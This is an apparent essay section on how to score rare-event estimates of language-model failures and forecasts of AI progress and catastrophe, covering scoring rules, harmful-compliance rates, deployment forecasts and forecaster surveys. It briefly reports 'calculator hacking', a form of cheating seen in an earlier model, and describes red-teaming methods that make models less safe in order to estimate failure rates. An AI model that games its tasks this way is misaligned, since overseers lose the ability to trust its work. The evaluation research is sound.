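The third parameter, γ, controls how much the rarest tokens count in the average. Parulekar and Liu multiply each token's loss by q^(α − 2 − γ). A tenfold error counts about the same at every level of rarity when γ = 0, but ten times as much for an event that is ten times rarer when γ = 1.

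### How the ranking changes

Parulekar and Liu tested four methods on Wu and Hilton's models and tokens. Two of them, ITGIS and MHIS, use importance sampling. They search for inputs that produce the token, focusing on where it is likely, then correct the estimate for that focus. If they find no such input, they return zero. QLD records the model's internal state on 65,536 inputs, splits each state into two parts and recombines the parts in every possible pair, which assumes they are independent. It tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method, GA-AMLS, approaches the rare output through a series of more likely steps. Its estimates are centred closer to the truth but vary more from token to token.

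The table shows average losses for the four-layer model. The first column comes from Wu and Hilton, and the other two come from Parulekar and Liu, with γ = 0.

| Method | Itakura-Saito, corrected estimates | Shifted-power, α = 1.5 | Shifted-power, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | – | 28 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS has a lower average loss than QLD when the penalties are symmetric (α = 1.5), but not when underestimates are penalized more (α = 2). The pattern is similar for the one-layer model, but the two methods nearly tie on the two-layer model at α = 1.5. The averages are sensitive to a few bad estimates. For example, about 98% of QLD's loss of 857 comes from the hexadecimal inputs. But the reversal doesn't depend on those few estimates, because QLD has the lower loss on all eight distributions at α =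 2, and GA-AMLS has the lower loss on six of the eight at α = 1.5.

The importance-sampling methods went from best to worst once nobody corrected their zero estimates. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug that had made QLD less accurate, which may explain part of the change. The huge losses in the last column also depend on ε. With their ε, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 3,000 if the true probability is one in a billion and about 30 million if it is one in 100,000. As with clipping in the log score, a different ε would give very different averages. Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude and found that GA-AMLS still beat QLD at α = 1.5, apart from the near-tie on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD stayed ahead for every ε at or above the value in their main results.

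The measured probabilities are uncertain. A token with a true probability of one in a billion should appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a standard error of 48%. Choosing tokens by their measured probability adds a bias, because a token this rare qualifies only if it appears at least five times. Those that qualify appear 6.2 times on average, so their measured probability is about 45% too high, and a perfect estimate of the true probability would look too low. When Parulekar and Liu left out tokens with fewer than 20 or 50 appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5. Its advantage was largest for the rarest tokens, where the measurements are least reliable, though it also did better among tokens that appeared 50 to 200 times.

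### Is the penalty a technical choice?

Parulekar and Liu suggest setting α to 1.5 for neutral comparisons of methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing the safety of a product, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. The last range covers very different attitudes to risk. A tenfold underestimate is penalized 100 times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate at α = 3, and about 350,000 times as heavily at α = 6. Experiments on language models can't show which value is right, because that depends on how harmful a failure or a false alarm would be. The people affected may also disagree, since a false alarm mostly hurts the company that delays its product, while a missed failure may hurt the public.

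But the choice is partly technical, because the parameters can change which estimate gets the best score. Parulekar and Liu argue that multiplying by q^(α − 2 − γ) creates no incentive to misreport, since the weight doesn't depend on the estimate. This is true only if the estimator knows q. For the estimator who thinks 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion are equally likely, setting α = 2 and γ = 0 makes the weight 1, and the best estimate is the average, 5 in a million. With α = 1.5 and γ = 0, 1 in a billion gets 100 times the weight of 1 in 100,000, and the best estimate falls to 1 in 10 million. Squared error on a logarithmic scale gives the same estimate, which is 50 times too low for predicting the number of failures.

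The reversal between QLD and GA-AMLS therefore partly reflects different choices about what to estimate. GA-AMLS is centred on the truth on a logarithmic scale, which α = 1.5 favours. Gneiting's advice about point forecasts also applies here, so evaluators should decide which quantity they want before choosing the loss. If they want the expected number of failures, they can set γ to α − 2, which makes every weight equal to 1. For α above 2, rarer events then count more in the average.

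There is a case for keeping the estimate separate from the safety margin. QLD tends to overestimate, which gives some protection, but nobody chose the size of the overestimate and it varies between tokens. A developer could instead take the more accurate estimate and multiply it by a known factor, such as ten, though a modest factor may not be enough. In one check on 12 tokens from the hexadecimal inputs, GA-AMLS's estimate for one token was at least 1,000 times too low. A regulator who can't tell in advance which estimates will be this far off might reasonably prefer QLD.

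Evaluators should fix α and γ before comparing methods. Otherwise, a company could choose the penalty that makes its preferred method look best.

### Harmful answers to real requests

The failures that worry developers are very different from single tokens produced by tiny models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a model would answer a given harmful request, such as one for help writing a scam email. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 such requests when they sampled one answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

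One method made a model less safe by altering its internal activity, sampled answers from the altered model, and reweighted them to match the original. Its results were close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples, but it used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The comparison is good evidence for failure rates of about 1 in 1,000, but much weaker evidence for rates below 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left out every request for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer. If the true chance of a harmful answer is 1 in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that the samples contain none and the request is left out. Otherwise, the measured rate is at least 1 in 10,000, so a perfect estimate looks at least ten times too low. The researchers also raised every estimate below one in a million to that level, which limits the penalty for an estimate of zero.

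Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, report an even larger saving. They mixed a model with a less safe version of itself in varying proportions, measured how often the mixtures complied with harmful requests, and extrapolated to the original model. They then took requests the model had never complied with in 100 tries and tested whether the estimates could identify those it complied with at least once in 100,000. This test measures only discrimination, since multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would not change the result. The result can help a developer decide which requests to investigate, but it does not show how many failures to expect.

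### From a small test to a large deployment

Developers also need to know what will happen when a model receives far more requests than any test contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used the chance that each test request produces a harmful output to forecast the highest such chance among a much larger number of requests.

The method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. If p is the chance of failure on the riskiest of n requests, then under this theory −ln(p) should shrink by a constant proportion each time n grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest request in 100 has a chance of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 requests and about 10⁻³·⁴ for 100,000. Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern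 to the ten riskiest requests in each test.

The experiment used requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100 to 1,000 test requests and mostly 10,000 or more in the simulated deployment. The baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the test requests instead of concentrating on the riskiest. The table gives errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

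| Forecast quantity | Their method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for the riskiest request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a risk threshold (1,000 test requests) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (1,000 test requests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, so its errors were more often on the cautious side.

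Jones and colleagues also report absolute errors, which were all below 0.02, but the probabilities were so small that a forecast of zero might have done about as well. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the probabilities were much higher. The absolute error rose to 0.172, even though the logarithmic error fell sharply to 0.17.

The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, and both used requests from the same source. Real deployments can involve billions of requests from users who change their behaviour when a new model comes out.

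In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked their forecasts against real use. They took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and had a new model write the next reply. For each of 20 types of misbehaviour, they used the share of replies that showed it as the forecast for the new model. After release, they measured the same types in real conversations with GPT-5.4.

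They compared these forecasts with a forecast of no change, which assumes that each type of misbehaviour will be as common as in the previous model. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 types, but its average log score was no better (p = 0.66).

| Actual change in rate | Simulation closer | No change closer |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 times | 3 | 6 |
| At least 1.5 times | 8 | 3 |
| All types | 11 | 9 |

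The second row is less encouraging than it looks, because it selects types by their outcome, and a forecast of no change is bound to do poorly on those that changed most. The simulation was better at predicting direction. Across the GPT-5 models in the study, it was right 84% of the time when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. On the types of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts also covers, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test. A forecast of no change gives no direction, so it can't be scored on this measure.

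Williams and colleagues handled zeros by adding half a failure to each count before comparing rates. A type of misbehaviour that never appears in 100,000 conversations then gets an estimated rate of 0.5 per 100,000. This sensibly avoids dividing by zero, but it means the method can't distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion without far more conversations.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that had appeared in an earlier model. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The Itakura-Saito loss is 16.7 for this underestimate and would be 2.1 for an overestimate by the same factor. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the live product, such as how tools behave. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect copy of the live product,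 the largest error for any type of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

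## Forecasts of AI capabilities

A year of AI research happens only once, so evaluators can't measure how likely each result was and have to grade forecasts of AI progress against one outcome per question. On many questions, the forecast that little will change has been badly wrong.

Between June and October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 172 questions to 169 superforecasters and experts. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of those questions were about AI performance on the International Mathematical Olympiad and on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the superforecasters and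 the experts assigned to the actual results.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

### Scoring a 2% forecast of something that happened

Suppose the Olympiad question had been whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level by July 2025. One did, so several possible forecasts would have received these scores.

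| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.955 | 3.77 |
| 8.6% (experts) | 0.835 | 2.45 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |

A hit rate counts every forecast below 50% as a "no", so it scores the superforecasters, the experts and a neutral predictor as equally wrong. The Brier score separates them only a little. Forecasting 2.3% instead of 0% improved the superforecasters' Brier score by less than 5%. The log score rewards that difference much more, and it also separates the superforecasters further from the experts.

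The superforecasters could still have scored better over many questions, because a forecast of 2.3% scores slightly better than one of 8.6% when the event doesn't happen. They would have needed about 17 such questions to make up their loss on the Olympiad question under the Brier score, and about 20 under the log score.

Calibration tests can reveal little from a single surprise. The superforecasters' forecast gave this event a 2.3% chance, so the Z of 6.5 from Spiegelhalter's test on this one question overstates the evidence against their calibration. The Olympiad was also the most surprising of the four AI results. If 38 independent questions each had a 2.3% chance of such a surprise, the chance of at least one would be 59%.

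The benchmark questions need a different comparison. Forecasters predicted scores, so the percentages in the table are presumably the probabilities they gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. The actual score always meets this threshold because it defines it, so a calibrated forecaster would give such outcomes 50% on average, not 100%. The same applies to the Olympiad if July 2025 is the cut-off only because the gold came then. Compared with 50%, the experts' average of 24.6% was low and the superforecasters' 9.7% was very low.

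An earlier experiment had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023 and found that superforecasters at the company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. The two studies overlap because forecasters in both underestimated the rapid progress on the MATH benchmark.

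Across all 38 tournament questions, superforecasters' accuracy was almost identical to that of experts forecasting in their own fields. Individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple algorithms, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the mix of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that they beat the trend algorithm.

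The participants expected much faster progress in climate technology than occurred, so they were not cautious about all technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

### A survey that got most benchmarks right

Forecasters who followed AI closely made better forecasts of benchmark results. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025 about the year ahead. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter and social media, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model, which the company announced while the survey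 was open.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecasts had 88% less squared error than a forecast of no change. For comparison, someone who predicts the direction of share prices correctly 55% of the time can expect at most about 0.6% less squared error than a forecast of no change.

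However, most of the 88% reduction in error came from expecting a large rise on every benchmark, rather than from knowledge of individual benchmarks. Simply assuming that every score would close half of its gap to 100%, regardless of what the benchmark tests, would have removed 84% of the error. One half was chosen with hindsight, but any fraction from a third to two-thirds would have removed at least 74%.

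The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion.) The median forecasts were on the right side of 50% for two of the three questions, a hit rate of 67%. Their average Brier score was 0.258 and their average log score 0.715, both slightly worse than the 0.250 and 0.693 for saying 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' skill, but they show that forecasts can have a respectable hit rate even when the probabilities are poor.

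Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, so their numeric forecasts can be tested for calibration. If the intervals are well calibrated, about 80% of them should contain the outcome.

| Question | Intervals | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern about AI | 111 | 73.0% |
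| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| AI companies' revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

Overall, about 77% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, close to the target, but the intervals cover only seven outcomes. If AI companies' revenue had grown more slowly, dozens of the intervals that missed would have been right. The shares describe how the group did in 2025, and seven outcomes are too few to establish that its members are well calibrated in general.

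*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of the next survey, suggested that the accurate benchmark forecasts, taken naively, imply that human-level AI is on track for 2030, the group's median date. The completed survey gives little support for this, because scores on one year of benchmark questions didn't differ significantly between respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The former averaged −0.014 and the latter +0.059, where higher is better (p = 0.39).

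### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing panel of 339 experts, who answer new questions every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

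A forecast for 2030 came true within weeks, but the test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out below the post. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the median forecast for 2026 corresponds to about two. Before GPT-5.2, the best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. The experts' forecasts were still too low, since the question was about the best score, which can't fall. But a difference of three problems is weaker evidence about the pace of AI than a gap of five years suggests.

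The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon look better so far. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. When the panel's spring 2026 survey opened on April 20, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On May 8, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

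The survey stayed open until May 11, so anyone who answered in the last few days could have seen the 3.1-hour figure, which would make their "no change" forecast 3.1 hours instead of 1.5. The AI Digest survey had the same problem, because 138 of its 413 ranked forecasters answered before the announcement of o3, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. Evaluators who compare forecasts with "no change" should therefore use the latest value available when each person answered.

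### "No change" and "the trend continues"

A record score cannot fall, so "no change" is the lowest possible forecast. Beating it requires only moderate optimism, which makes it a weak baseline for most AI benchmarks. A forecast that the trend will continue is harder to beat, but the evaluator has to decide what the trend is.

OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of about 24% for o3 at the end of 2024, but the highest score in Epoch AI's own tests of the model was about 18.7%. The record at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. The table extends the 2025 change through 2026 in three ways.

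| Forecast for the end of 2026 | If 2025 began at 24% | If 2025 began at 18.7% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 41% | 41% |
| Same rise in percentage points | 57% | 63% |
| Same rise in log-odds | 60% | 67% |
| Same proportional growth | 69% | 89% |

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the actual score had reached 94% by September 2026. Every version of the trend was too low but more accurate than a forecast of "no change". Because the trend forecasts range from 57% to 89%, an evaluator who chose among them after the result was known could make the same human forecaster look good or bad by comparison.

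Extrapolating a benchmark score by a constant number of percentage points is rarely sensible, because scores tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. Todd came to think that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, and that he had forecast too little progress early on because he missed this. Assuming proportional growth suits low scores but eventually predicts scores above 100%. Extrapolating in log-odds avoids both problems, but those forecasts also fell well short here.

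The usual trend forecast for METR's time horizon assumes a constant doubling time. The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling about every seven months from the 1.5 hours at the start of the survey. Todd's forecast of six hours implies a doubling about every four months from the same start. By May, a forecast of no change was already off by a factor of two. The best result by the end of December will determine which doubling time was closer.

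Both references were too low for revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. (Epoch AI's estimate counts only OpenAI and Anthropic.) Many respondents to the AI Digest survey expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew to nearly five times as much, reaching $30.4 billion.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Revenue |
|---|---|
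| No change | $6.4 billion |
| Survey median | $16 billion |
| Tripling | $19.2 billion |
| Actual | $30.4 billion |

The survey median has a squared error 64% lower than a forecast of "no change", but it is worse than a forecast of tripling. This is partly excusable because the survey showed respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, and tripling that would have given only $14.1 billion.

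On public opinion, a forecast of no change was much more accurate than the survey's median forecast. At the end of 2024, about 0.4% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The survey's median forecast for a year later was 2%, and the result was 0.625%. The respondents underestimated the industry's growth but greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about it. A single baseline for "AI progress" would hide this difference, so it makes sense to compare forecasts with both "no change" and a trend fixed in advance, and to report benchmarks, revenue and social effects separately.

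### What the direction of errors can show

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

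Todd applied the same test to his own forecasts. He had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September. He had forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, and he puts the actual score at 53% by the end of 2025. That is higher than the 33% reported for GPT-5.2, perhaps because it comes from a different set of problems. The results fell within his stated range for three of his five formal forecasts, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

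Counting errors by direction is a reasonable test of bias. If forecasts are medians, about half of the outcomes should be above them. A large majority of outcomes on one side suggests that the forecasts were biased in the opposite direction. But the count ignores the size of each error. The superforecasters' revenue forecast and Todd's FrontierMath forecast each count as one underestimate, although the first was close and the second was off by a factor of three.

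The count also can't be used to rank forecasters, because someone who predicted 100% on every benchmark would never underestimate anything. Errors in timing are also hard to judge. Todd suggests that company leaders' predictions for the next six months tended to come true in six to 18 months. That may be a small error in absolute terms, but at the upper end, events took three times as long as the leaders predicted.

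How a forecast should be judged also depends on whether it was meant as a median. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, described the course of events its authors thought most likely, but their median forecast was later. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he examined. Although the scenario was slightly too fast, its authors' median forecasts could have been too slow.

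Reviews done before the deadline are also biased towards finding underestimates. Many of the forecasts Todd examined were for the end of 2026. A forecast of a record score is known to be too low as soon as the record passes it, but it can't be known to be too high until the year ends. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives medians for 20 record scores, and eight have been passed two months before the deadline. All eight known errors are then underestimates, although the final split may be ten and ten. Todd allows for this in one case, since he thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue may prove too high. The same bias affects questions about when something will first happen, such as an Olympiad gold, because they can be settled early only if the event happens early.

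These objections don't explain away the largest misses. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. The median can't be converted into a score, however, because it shows only that the typical researcher put half of the probability after 2054. That researcher could have given 2026 a chance of 5% or 0.01%, which the log score would treat very differently. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which yields a Brier score of 0.865 and a log score of 2.66.

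Repeated revisions in the same direction can be evidence of bias even before any outcome is known, because forecasters who are using their information well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise. The expert panel has twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 10 a "technology of the epoch". The Forecasting Research Institute found that, over nine months, the average expected rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. One upward revision may reflect surprising news, but several more would suggest that the panel was adjusting too slowly.

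### Why many misses may be one piece of evidence

Twenty underestimates are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because outcomes in AI are far from independent. A better training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use within the same few months, and then increase sales. The chance of 20 median forecasts all being too low would be about one in a million if the outcomes were independent, but it is higher when they rise together.

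Suppose each forecast error is the sum of a part shared by all 20 questions and a part specific to that question. All these parts are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, centred on zero, so the forecasts are unbiased and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5. All 20 forecasts are too low only if the shared part pushes outcomes up by more than any specific part pulls them down. The chance of this is 1 in 21, the same as the chance that one particular draw out of 21 is the largest.

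The same assumption shows how little the extra questions add. If n errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is as informative as the average of this many independent errors:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation | Independent questions that 20 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |

There are signs that errors in AI forecasts are highly correlated, though nobody has measured the correlation precisely. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate quite closely with those on the other three benchmarks in the survey, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying level of capability. Todd gives a single main reason for his early misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new trends, but the faster trend continued.

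How strongly the 2022 tournament counts against its forecasters depends on how correlated its four AI outcomes were. If the outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7%, and about a 1 in 25 chance of one as low as the experts' 24.6%. If they were effectively one outcome measured four times, the chances would be about 1 in 10 and 1 in 4. The true figures lie in between, so the evidence that the superforecasters were miscalibrated is fairly strong, and the evidence that the experts were is modest.

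Proper scoring rules remain proper when questions share causes, since the best report on each question is still the true probability. However, shared causes change the margin of error around the average score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. These would help most by covering more years, because adding a sixth benchmark to a survey about 2025 would reveal little that the first five had not.

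### Language models as forecasters of AI

Language models now forecast AI progress. FutureEval, Metaculus's contest between models and people, includes questions about AI, but its headline scores combine all subjects and so measure general forecasting ability. That ability is itself an AI capability that people have tried to forecast. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected from current trends that AI systems could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. By summer 2026, the ten best bots were almost level with the professionals. This result isn't quite comparable with the projection, which was for models given a standard prompt. The gap also depends heavily on which bots are included. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots was still 12.08 points per question behind the professionals.

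More direct evidence comes from tests in which models predict the results of AI research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked models which had done better on most of the benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method was newer than the training data of the main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was right 77% of the time after extra training on 6,000 older pairs, and about 52% of the time without that training, even with access to earlier papers.

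A neutral predictor has no advantage here, because there are only two answers and either method can be listed first. Wen and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders and counted the model as wrong if it chose a different method when the order was reversed. A model that always chose the method listed first would therefore score zero.

This rule also lowers the expected score from guessing, since a model that guessed independently each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs. Wen and colleagues' description of the untrained models as no better than random guessing holds only if the guesser gives the same answer in both orders. A score of 52% could come from a model that was consistent on 70% of the pairs and right on 74% of those. The share of consistent answers and the hit rate among them would be more informative than the combined figure.

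*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) repeated the exercise with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. After training, a small model with 8 billion parameters was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which had no special training. A version trained to explain its reasoning before answering scored 71.4%. Before training, the small model scored only 20% to 30%, more likely because many of its answers were inconsistent or unusable and counted as wrong than because it chose the worse method that often. If it had, reversing its answers would have made it right 70% to 80% of the time, about as often as the trained versions.

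Both studies left out the neutral outcome. Wen and colleagues removed ties. Mule and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations of that leaderboard's scores, and their "hard" pairs, with a gap of about one standard deviation, would be easy compared with a researcher's choice between two similar ideas. A hit rate of 77% on these pairs is therefore weak evidence of how often the models would be right when two methods perform almost equally well.

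The newer study's 869 test pairs aren't all independent evidence either, because they come from at most 693 methods, so one unusually good method can decide several comparisons. Mule and colleagues also drew the training and test methods from the same years, instead of keeping the newest for testing, so the text the models were trained on may have included some of the results. They checked for this with pairs from 2024 onwards in other fields, and report that the trained models kept some of their ability on those pairs.

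Wen and colleagues compared their system with people on 45 pairs of research ideas about language models. Five specialists judged each pair, and their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, while the system was right 64.4% of the time. The difference is seven pairs, or roughly 1.5 standard errors if the two sets of answers were independent. The comparison with people is therefore much less certain than the system's 77% accuracy on the full test. The system was also right 63.6% of the time in a test based on 35 unpublished ideas, which could not have been in any model's training data.

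These hit rates would be more useful if each prediction came with a probability. A laboratory that can run only ten experiments needs to know which predictions are nearly certain and which are close to a coin toss. Models may not supply good probabilities without further work. The model that estimated its own chances of resolving open conjectures was far too confident, whereas most human forecasts of AI in mathematics have been too low.

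## Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Evaluators can grade most forecasts of AI benchmark results within a year or two. A forecast that AI will wipe out humanity concerns a single event, usually has a deadline decades away, and cannot be graded if it comes true because no one would be alive to grade it.

The best-known forecasts of AI catastrophe come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its median forecasts for human extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts, according to *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* by the pseudonymous blogger titotal. The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern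 about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Later figures are often higher, but many describe different events. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a meeting on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's figure has no deadline and no definition of "badly", so it can't be scored.

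### What a century without extinction would show

The table scores the tournament's two medians under both outcomes.

| Outcome by 2100 | Brier, 0.38% forecast | Brier, 3% forecast | Log, 0.38% forecast | Log, 3% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extinction | 0.00001 | 0.0009 | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| Extinction | 0.992 | 0.941 | 5.57 | 3.51 |

If humanity survives, the Brier scores will differ by less than 0.001. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each forecast made the outcome, will be 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03 in favour of the superforecasters. Someone who initially considered the two forecasts equally likely to be right would then be 50.7% confident in the lower one. Reaching a ratio of 20 would take about 112 such centuries. Scoring each year separately wouldn't help, because the yearly log scores add up to the same total.

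Survival is better evidence against high forecasts. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. A century without extinction would favour a forecast of 0.38% over one of 33% by a still modest likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

Extinction would favour the experts' median over the superforecasters' by a ratio of 7.9, but nobody could collect the score. This also ruins the incentive to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q, reports p, and will receive 1 minus the Brier score if humanity survives. The expected payment is:

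(1 − q)(1 − p²)

This is largest when p is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. It is an extreme case of weighting a score by the outcome, because extinction gets no weight.

Forecasts of catastrophes smaller than extinction can be scored even if the catastrophe happens, because there would be survivors to score them. The tournament's median forecasts of the probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 were about 2.1% among superforecasters and 12% among experts. But if no such catastrophe happened by then, the outcome would favour the lower forecast by a likelihood ratio of only 1.11.

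### Does short-term accuracy help?

One substitute for scoring long-term forecasts is to trust those of people who have done well on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this approach using the tournament's 38 resolved questions. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

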